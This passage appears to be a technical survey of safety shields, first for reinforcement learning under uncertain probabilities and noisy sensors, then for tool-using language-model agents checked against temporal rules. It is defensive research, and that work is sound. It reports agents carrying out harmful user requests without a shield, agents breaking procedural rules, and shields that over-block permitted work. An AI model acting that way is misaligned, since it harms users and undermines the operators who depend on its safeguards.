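*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends this construction to unknown probabilities. The designer samples each action many times in each state and uses the counts to compute an interval for the probability of each outcome with the standard Clopper–Pearson method. Each interval misses the true value with probability at most τ, so the chance that at least one of the ψ intervals misses is at most ψτ. The designer chooses τ so that ψτ is small, for example 5%.

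The shield assumes that an adversary picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow. A monitor stores the state of the formula's automaton and the remaining violation budget. The agent divides the budget as before, but the average must now stay within the current budget whichever probabilities the adversary picks.

Suppose the risk budget is 5% and an action leads to either a dry or an icy stretch. Based on the samples, the probability of ice is between 10% and 30%. The lowest achievable risk is 1% from the dry stretch and 10% from the icy one. In the worst case, the action's lowest achievable risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%, so the shield allows it. The agent can use the remaining budget later, for instance by raising the dry stretch's budget from 1% to 2.8%. A shield that used only the 20% estimate would let the agent raise the dry stretch's budget to 3.7%. If the probability of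 ice were actually 30%, the total risk would then be 5.6%, which exceeds the 5% budget.

The paper proves that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it allows stays within the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. The shield is also approximately optimal, meaning that for any policy that is safe in this sense, it allows one with almost the same return. The gap vanishes if the designer computes the least achievable risks exactly. If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every allowed policy also stays within the limit on the real system. As more samples narrow the intervals, the agent loses less return relative to the best truly safe policy.

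No number of samples can prove that an outcome is impossible. The designer therefore has to know which transitions exist or assume that every real one has at least some minimum probability, which the designer cannot check from the samples. If the minimum is 5%, the chance that 200 samples all miss a given possible outcome is at most 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 28,000.

The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the designer could build them, and their agents earned more reward as the samples increased. With few samples, the intervals for a slippery Pacman game were too wide to build a shield. Agents whose shields used single estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed the required safety level with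 small and moderate samples. The safety figures are coarse because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and each setting had three training runs.

The sampling took place in a simulator, so the guarantee does not ensure safety while a designer collects data in the real world. The theorems also cover only safety formulas and assume that the shield can observe every part of the state that matters for safety.

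In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent collects the data while it trains under a shield. A cautious shield may block the actions that would narrow its probability intervals. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% and allows it. Both count only the risk over a fixed number of future steps, not the risk the agent has already taken, so neither bounds the total risk.

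### When a neural network reads the sensor

The uncertainty often comes from the sensor. An aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera may use a neural network to estimate its distance and angle from the centre line, and these estimates are sometimes wrong. Scarbro and colleagues have the network output a set of possible states instead of a single one. They use conformal prediction to calculate how large the sets must be from labelled images that the network was not trained on. The set for a new image then contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%, provided the new image comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

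The designer first builds an ordinary shield that assumes perfect perception. The conformal shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield would allow it in every state in the set. If one state in the set requires a left turn and another requires a right turn, the conformal shield may leave the aircraft with no allowed action.

The 99% is an average over the situations in the labelled data, and the shield changes which situations occur. Suppose the set contains the true state in 99% of images taken near the centre line but 70% of those taken near the edge. If 90% of the labelled images are from near the centre, the overall rate is 96%. For an aircraft that spends half its time near the edge, the rate is 84.5%. Scarbro and colleagues therefore do not claim the safety guarantee they wanted for each action. They suggest collecting new data with the shielded aircraft, recalibrating and repeating,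 but each recalibration changes the shield, which changes the data again.

The same circle arises when a robot's plans change how the people around it move, which *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes as a chicken-and-egg problem. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) transfers a guarantee from one policy to the next by bounding how far the update can shift the data. An alternative is to adjust the size of the sets continually during use, which *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines with a belief-support shield. However, according to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, this approach generally gives no probabilistic guarantee for the controller.

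Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 images and divided the robot's safe positions and angles into 15 states. Raising the probability that the set contains the true state from 95% to 99.5% reduced failures but made the robot get stuck much more often. The robot completed more runs at 95% than it did with a shield that used only the network's single best guess, but it completed fewer at the higher settings.

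### A sensor that errs 2% of the time

A conformal set depends only on the latest image. A robot that remembers earlier readings can do much better if it also tracks probabilities. Suppose a robot faces two doors, one leading to the target and the other to a pit, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Its sensor identifies the right door 98% of the time.

As in the Tiger task, a reading that may be wrong never shrinks the belief support, so a belief-support shield blocks both doors forever. But each reading favouring a door multiplies the odds on that door by 0.98/0.02 = 49, so three agreeing readings give odds of 49³, or about 118,000 to 1.

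The 2% is itself an estimate. If the sensor misread 10 of 500 labelled examples, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its error rate runs from roughly 1% to 4%. Even at 4%, three readings are nearly conclusive:

| Agreeing readings | Belief support | Probability of the named door, 2% errors | Probability of the named door, 4% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both doors | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | Both doors | 98% | 96% |
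| 2 | Both doors | 99.96% | 99.83% |
| 3 | Both doors | 99.999% | 99.993% |

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If glare on the lens makes the sensor repeat the same mistake, three agreeing readings may provide no more evidence than one.

### Tracking a range of beliefs

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield from this kind of reasoning. They assume that the designer knows how actions change the state and has labelled data on how the sensor misreads it. For each state, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each reading. These probabilities do not depend on how often the agent visits the state, so the intervals remain valid when its behaviour changes. Fog could still invalidate the intervals if all the labelled images come from clear days.

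Because the misreading rates are uncertain, the same history is consistent with many probability distributions over states. The shield tracks an envelope, a set that contains all of them. In one of their examples, the probability of state 1 is between 40% and 60% before a reading. The reading has a probability of 70–90% in state 1 and 20–40% in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if all the uncertain values are as unfavourable as possible:

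0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%.

With the most favourable values it is 87%, so the new envelope runs from 54% to 87%.

With more states, the exact set of distributions quickly becomes too complicated to store, so the shield keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability, which it computes by linear programming. These bounds may include distributions that could not occur, which makes the shield stricter but not less safe. They also allow the misreading rates to change at every step, although a real sensor's rates may be constant.

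As in conformal shielding, the designer starts with a shield for perfect vision. The new shield allows an action if, under every distribution in the envelope, the perfect-vision shield would allow it with probability at least β. In the example, an action that is safe only in state 1 is allowed when β is 50% but not when it is 60%.

The guarantee keeps the two kinds of probability apart. Let λ now be the confidence that all the intervals contain the true rates. Let γ be the least probability that the system stays in the safe set of states for one more step when the perfect-vision shield allows the action. Then, with probability at least λ over the labelled data, the designer gets a shield for which

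Pr(safe for *H* steps) ≥ (βγ)^*H*.

If many teams each collected their own data and built a shield with λ = 95%, on average at least 95% of them would have a shield that meets this guarantee. The others would have no guarantee. More labelled data can raise λ or narrow the intervals but does not change (βγ)^*H*, which depends on the threshold, the dynamics and the length of the run.

High confidence requires a lot of data. A system with 16 states and 16 readings has 256 intervals, so for an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have at most about a 0.02% chance of missing the true value. The second factor falls quickly as the run gets longer. With β = 95% and γ = 1, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 36%. Raising that guarantee to 90% would require a threshold β of about 99.5%.

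### Four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four systems. TaxiNet models the aircraft on the taxiway, with misreading rates from real taxiing data. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Obstacle and Refuel are grid worlds adapted from Carr and colleagues, with added sensor noise. In Refuel, the agent also can no longer directly observe whether it has crashed or has fuel left.

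They compared the envelope with two simpler designs of their own, one that tracks a single distribution based on the best estimates and one that tracks 500 sampled distributions. They also tested two existing designs, a shield that uses only the latest reading and the belief-support shield of Carr and colleagues. All five shields filtered the actions of an agent trained without a shield. When a shield overrode an action, it chose at random among the allowed actions.

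Each entry below gives the percentage of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, in that order. The figures are for the threshold with the fewest failures:

| Shield | TaxiNet (16 states, 16 readings, 20 steps) | Obstacle (50 states, 3 readings, 25 steps) | CartPole (82 states, 82 readings, 15 steps) | Refuel (344 states, 29 readings, 30 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Too slow | Too slow |
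| Sampled distributions | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Single distribution | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Latest reading only | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Belief support | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too many beliefs |

Scarbro and Mangal call the belief-support shield sound but often too conservative to be usable. On TaxiNet and Obstacle it completed no runs, because it treats a state with a 0.01% probability like one with a 49% probability. In CartPole, where a single reading almost identifies the state, it did as well as the other shields. Its few failures on TaxiNet may come from its model, which was based on point estimates and so can rule out a misreading that is possible but never occurred in the data.

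The envelope had fewer failures than the single distribution on both systems where it could run. On Obstacle, it achieved this mainly by getting stuck, and fewer than half as many runs finished safely as with the single distribution. On TaxiNet, the advantage is less certain than it looks in the table, because each entry is the best of up to nine thresholds, judged on the same 200 runs that the table reports. In a further experiment, with misreading rates chosen to cause failures, the envelope failed in 27% of runs at best and the single distribution in 29.5%. The envelope got stuck in 19.5% of those runs, and the single distribution in only 0.5%.

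With settings chosen instead to maximize completed runs, the shield using a single distribution finished 63% of TaxiNet runs and 42% of Obstacle runs safely, compared with 53% and 31% for the shield using the envelope. In Refuel, the shield that used only the latest reading finished 97% of runs safely and never got stuck, but the other 3% failed.

The guaranteed minimums were far below the observed results. For TaxiNet with β = 90%, the guaranteed minimum was 12% of runs avoiding failure, and 74.5% did. For Obstacle with β = 95%, the minimum was 28%, and about 94% of runs avoided failure. Stuck runs count as successes in these figures because the guarantee covers only staying safe.

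Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with conformal shielding, using data from the simulated taxiway. At its most cautious setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At its most permissive, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The shield using the single distribution finished 38% of runs safely, against 25% for the conformal shield at its best setting. The comparison did not test how each method performs when the agent's behaviour changes the data.

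Computing time limits the envelope to small models. On TaxiNet, each decision took an average of 83 milliseconds with the envelope, 21 with sampled distributions, and less than 0.01 with a single distribution. Sampling can miss the worst distribution, so it lacks the envelope's guarantee.

### What paid sensing and co-safe goals would require

None of these shields guarantees that an agent with hidden state and costly sensors finishes its task. A deadline removes one obstacle by turning a co-safe mission into a safety requirement, which robust shielding already handles when the state is visible. Without a deadline, an agent could stay within its violation budget forever and never finish.

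Hidden state requires a new table. In place of the worst-case cost *V*ⱼ(*b*), it would need the highest probability of success that some strategy can guarantee from a probability distribution *b*, with *j* steps and a sensing budget *r* left. Call this *W*ⱼ(*b*, *r*). For *j* = 0, it is the probability that *b* gives to having completed the task. For *j* ≥ 1, a cautious version would be

*W*ⱼ(*b*, *r*) = max over (*a*, *m*) with *g*(*m*) ≤ *r* of [ min over possible rates of Σ Pr(*z*) · *W*ⱼ₋₁(*b*_*z*, *r* − *g*(*m*)) ].

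The sum runs over the possible reports *z*, and *b*_*z* is the distribution after report *z*. The sensing budget can remain a hard limit, because the amount of budget each reading uses is known and only the mission's success is uncertain. The agent would have to divide its violation budget among reports, since it cannot see the next state.

The two-door example illustrates the trade-off such a table would show between sensing cost and the probability of success. Suppose each reading costs 1 and the robot may open a door only if it is at least 99.9% sure. The readings favoring one door must then outnumber those favoring the other by two. With a budget of 2, the robot reaches the target with probability 0.98² = 96%. If the two readings disagree, it is as unsure as it was at the start. A budget of 4 lets it try again, which raises the probability to 99.8%. No finite budget makes success certain,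 so *V*ⱼ is infinite for every deadline.

Like the expected sensing cost, this table depends on probability distributions, so it is much harder to compute than *V*ⱼ, even with a deadline. An envelope would keep the calculation conservative, but the existing one is already too slow for models with 82 states. Each observation mode would also need its own labelled data, and the designer would have to check whether the errors in repeated readings are independent.

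Greater uncertainty about the model can also lead an agent to measure less, as Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023) find in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, which combines costly measurements with uncertain transition probabilities. Suppose a detour costs 3, and a reading that costs 1 shows whether the direct route is blocked. If the route is blocked 30% of the time, looking first costs 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 on average, which is less than the detour. If the designer knows only that the probability is between 10% and 90%, looking first costs 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 in the worst case, so a robust agent takes the detour without looking. Krale and colleagues propose a correction that makes the agent measure more, at a bounded extra cost.

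## Temporal shields for language-model agents that use tools

A large language model becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as a function that looks up an order or one that issues a refund. The model writes the tool's name and arguments as text, the program runs the call and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model ends the task.

A tool call corresponds to an action. A call that only reads data is a sensor reading, which may incur a fee, cause a delay or reduce privacy. Records the agent has not read are hidden state. Benchmarks for such agents already have this structure. In *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, the agent can read or change the database only through tool calls. *τ²-Bench* (2025) and the banking benchmark *τ-Knowledge* (2026) describe their tasks as POMDPs with two players, the agent and the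 customer. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which uses customer records, describes its tasks as finite-horizon POMDPs.

### A refund agent with one paid lookup

Suppose a customer asks for a refund. The account has a flag that shows whether the customer's identity is verified, and the agent does not know whether the flag is set. It has three calls. "Lookup" reads the flag and costs 1, while "refund" and "close" are free. Closing the case ends the session. The requirement is "no refund until identity is verified, and the case is eventually closed":

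(¬refund **U** (verified ∨ closed)) ∧ **F** closed

The words "or closed" let the agent close a case in which the customer's identity is never verified. The formula is co-safe, and its automaton has four states:

| Current state | No label holds | Refund, not verified | Verified, still open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Unverified | Failed | Verified | Done |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified | Done |
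| Done (accepting) | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

If the flag is set, the automaton is in "verified" from the start. If not, it is in "unverified". The initial belief contains both possibilities. With a deadline of three calls, the budget-and-deadline shield decides as follows:

| Situation | Lookup | Refund | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, budget 0 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
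| Start, budget 1 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| After a lookup, flag set | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| After a lookup, flag not set | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The shield blocks a refund at the start because the flag might not be set. After a lookup and a refund, the agent has one call left, and the shield allows only "close".

With a budget of 0, the agent can meet the requirement only by refusing every refund. The company may therefore add that a verified customer must get the refund before the case closes: ¬verified ∨ (¬closed **U** refund). Closing the case without a refund is now wrong if the customer is verified, and giving a refund is wrong if the customer is not. The shield therefore cannot start with a budget of 0, and with a budget of 1 it makes the agent begin with the lookup.

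### Four systems and how far they look ahead

Between December 2025 and October 2026, four research groups published systems that check tool calls against temporal requirements. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented Agent-C in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, and Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) presented ContrAgent in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. The other two are *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) and *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026). All four enforce prohibitions, but they treat unfinished duties differently:

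| System | Language of the requirements | When it checks | If a duty is still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Predicates such as "before" and "after", translated into first-order logic | While the model writes each call | Reports an error |
| ContrAgent | Temporal logic for finite runs, split into assumptions and guarantees | Before each call runs | Reminds the agent, then records a failure |
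| CaMeLoT | Computation tree logic, which can refer to all paths or to some path | Before the first call, on the whole plan | Rejects the plan |
| MENTOR | Temporal logic for finite runs, plus constraints on arguments | Before each call runs, and optionally while the model writes it | Refuses to let the agent stop, up to a limit on calls |

Agent-C uses a solver to test whether a run that includes the proposed tool call could still satisfy the requirements. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. The solver can assume that future tool calls return whatever results would satisfy the requirements. Suppose every reservation requires a later payment, and payment requires a successful identity check. Agent-C allows a reservation before the identity check, because the check might succeed. If the check then fails, the agent can't make the required payment. A worst-case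 shield would require the identity check before the reservation.

ContrAgent can miss a different kind of trap because it checks each contract separately. One contract might require a refund for every approved case, while another forbids refunds once a case is archived. If the agent archives an approved case before issuing the refund, it has not yet irreversibly broken either contract, but it can no longer satisfy both.

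In advance, MENTOR computes a game in which the environment chooses the result of each tool call. It then uses a strategy template, as in *Follow the STARs*, to mark which calls are unsafe and which make progress. When it blocks a call, it suggests one that would help. The suggestion matters because a language model may not find an allowed call by itself. In one run with DynaGuard, a rival system that uses a language model as a judge, the judge blocked 50 calls in a row while the agent cycled through the same three.

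CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads. In CaMeL, a language model writes its plan as a short Python program. CaMeLoT turns this program into a finite model and checks every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the language model receives that path as a counterexample and repairs the plan. For example, a rule can require that every incident ticket the program opens is later resolved or escalated.

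That guarantee covers the calls in the plan but not whether they succeed, because CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes. It also models a loop in the plan as able to continue or stop after each round. Unless loops are assumed to end, the model includes a run that never leaves the loop, so a plan that closes its ticket after the loop would fail the check. MENTOR can require a confirmed result, such as a successful booking, but it can't make a booking tool work. After 25 calls on its main benchmark, it no longer blocks the agent from finishing.

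### Results on benchmarks

The table shows results for some of the agents. "Success" for Agent-C means completing the task without breaking a rule. For MENTOR it means passing all five attempts at a task:

| System and tasks | Agent | Measure | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, shop | Qwen3-32B | Success | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Agent-C, shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Success | 76.5% | 80.5% |
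| Agent-C, airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Success | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Agent-C, airline | GPT-5 | Success | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| ContrAgent, seven services | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Permitted tasks completed | 91% | 90% |
| ContrAgent, seven services | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forbidden tasks refused | 32% | 98% |
| MENTOR, airline | GPT-5.4 mini | Success in all five | 34% | 61% |
| MENTOR, airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Success in all five | 55% | 64% |
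| MENTOR, bank | Llama 3.1 8B | Success in all five | 0% | 76% |

Agents with Agent-C followed the rules in every run. This mostly confirms a theorem, as the zero violations in the grid worlds did, because Kamath and colleagues scored the agents on the same policies that Agent-C enforced. The gains in success are more informative, but they are large only for the weaker models. The shield still mattered for stronger models when users tried to misuse the agent. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the shop tasks that involved misuse. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time per task by 44%.

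ContrAgent's advantage was that it rarely interfered with permitted tasks. An agent given the written procedures in its prompt refused 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones. A second language model that judged each call reduced completion to 24%. Xiao and colleagues also used ContrAgent to score recorded runs from *τ²-Bench*. Claude 3.7 got the right final result in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule at least once on every one of those tasks. Most of these violations were minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn.

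MENTOR made agents more consistent, but it did not always raise the share of tasks they solved at least once in five attempts. For GPT-5.4 mini, that share fell from 95% to 86% in one domain. Across the proprietary models, it fell in five of eight comparisons, mostly by small amounts that could be chance. A wrong rule could cause such a drop by blocking the right solution on every attempt.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. In 22 cases, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both CaMeLoT and CaMeL. In the other 75, the two systems agreed 59 times on whether to allow the plan. In a separate test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to check, so this second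 test shows what CaMeLoT can express but doesn't measure how often it would help.

A newer system, *Soteria* (2026), also verifies that every path through a plan includes the required follow-up actions. On the Toolathlon benchmark, its agents completed 9.3–18.6% of tasks without violations. The best unguarded agent completed 30.2% of tasks, but only 11.6% without violations. On conversational tasks, *Soteria* costs more than competing systems because it makes a new plan at every turn.

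### No belief and no price for a lookup

None of the four systems tracks a set of possible database states or assigns a penalty to lookups. Agent-C avoids hidden state by reading the database directly, through functions that the tool's developers provide, so it can check who owns an order even if the agent has not looked. In the refund example, such a shield would read the flag without penalty and allow or block the refund accordingly. This works only if the shield is allowed to see the data and the penalty for reading it is small.

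MENTOR's game allows each call to have different results, but it tracks only the results observed so far. CaMeLoT treats values that can't be determined in advance as untrusted, and it doesn't include the option of using extra resources to learn more about them.

ContrAgent comes closest to a sensing budget because its contracts can limit how often an agent calls a tool, for example to at most two lookups. But ContrAgent only counts lookups and does not work out how many the agent will need later. An agent could use both on irrelevant accounts and have none left for the one that matters, whereas the budget-and-deadline shield would have kept one in reserve.

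*Belief-State Engine* (2026) tracks hidden state for a language model. A separate program computes the probability of each possible state and passes these probabilities to the model, which chooses an action. A shield could use the same probabilities as its belief, but the engine does not block actions, and it needs a POMDP model of the environment.

### Obstacles to a worst-case guarantee

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that standard temporal logic gives yes-or-no answers, while the safety of an agent that acts partly at random is a matter of probability. This complicates any proof that the agent itself is safe. A shield can avoid the problem because its guarantee covers every agent that obeys the shield, but the guarantee still depends on the model of the environment, the labels and the requirements.

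The refund example needed a complete list of what each call could do. A real database has too many possible contents to list, and a customer can reply with anything. The designer can group the results into a few labels and assume that a call can return any of them. As with robots, the guarantee can fail if the designer leaves out a real outcome, but allowing for every conceivable outcome can make it unattainable. For example, if "close" can return an error every time, no shield can guarantee that it will succeed by any deadline.

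Other users of the database may also change the flag between the lookup and the refund. If an employee can clear it at any moment, a worst-case shield would never allow a refund, however many times the agent checked it. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data. A tool that checks the flag and issues the refund in a single step would make this assumption unnecessary.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) instead builds a shield from logs. In one experiment, it used 4,000 recorded episodes from a file-system sandbox and allowed a 5% risk. The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the next state in the simplified model depends only on the current state and action. This assumption can fail if the simplification discards important information about the past.

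Even with a good model, the shield has to interpret what the tools return. MENTOR uses another language model to turn free text into labels, such as whether a distance is below 500 km. A wrong label has the same effect as a misread sensor. In one domain, an agent based on Qwen3 passed all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but on only 5% when Qwen3 supplied them. Without a shield, the same agent passed all five attempts on 33% of tasks, so it did worse with a badly labelled shield than with no shield.

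Anand and colleagues reply that labelling is simple for modern models, and a small model they trained to do it reached 68%. They acknowledge that labelling with a model still makes the shield less predictable, and suggest studying fixed rules as a replacement. ContrAgent already uses fixed patterns, but these can't judge the meaning of a free-form message.

The requirements can also be wrong. The refund formula above does not limit the number of refunds, so with a deadline of four calls the shield would let the agent pay a verified customer twice. MENTOR has one language model translate a company's manual into formulas, another write test cases, and a third settle disagreements. Anand and colleagues say that agreement between the formulas and the tests is evidence but not proof. They note that human experts also find this translation difficult, and they expect it to become more reliable as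 models improve. Xiao and colleagues had people inspect the contracts before use and left fully automatic translation to future work.

Kamath and colleagues report that rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same results as handwritten ones in a test on shop tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues have the model choose from ten templates, such as "*b* only after *a*", and ordinary code then produces the formula. This gave valid formulas for all 97 AgentDojo tasks, whereas one small model that wrote formulas directly did so for only 12. But a valid formula can still express the wrong requirement, and the templates captured exactly the required actions in only 85 tasks.

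Benchmarks can contain similar mistakes. Anand and colleagues excluded SOP-Bench from their main results because its scoring ignores the arguments of tool calls. In 68% of the patient-intake runs that the benchmark counted as successes, an unshielded Qwen3 agent had registered a patient with details that contradicted its own lookups.
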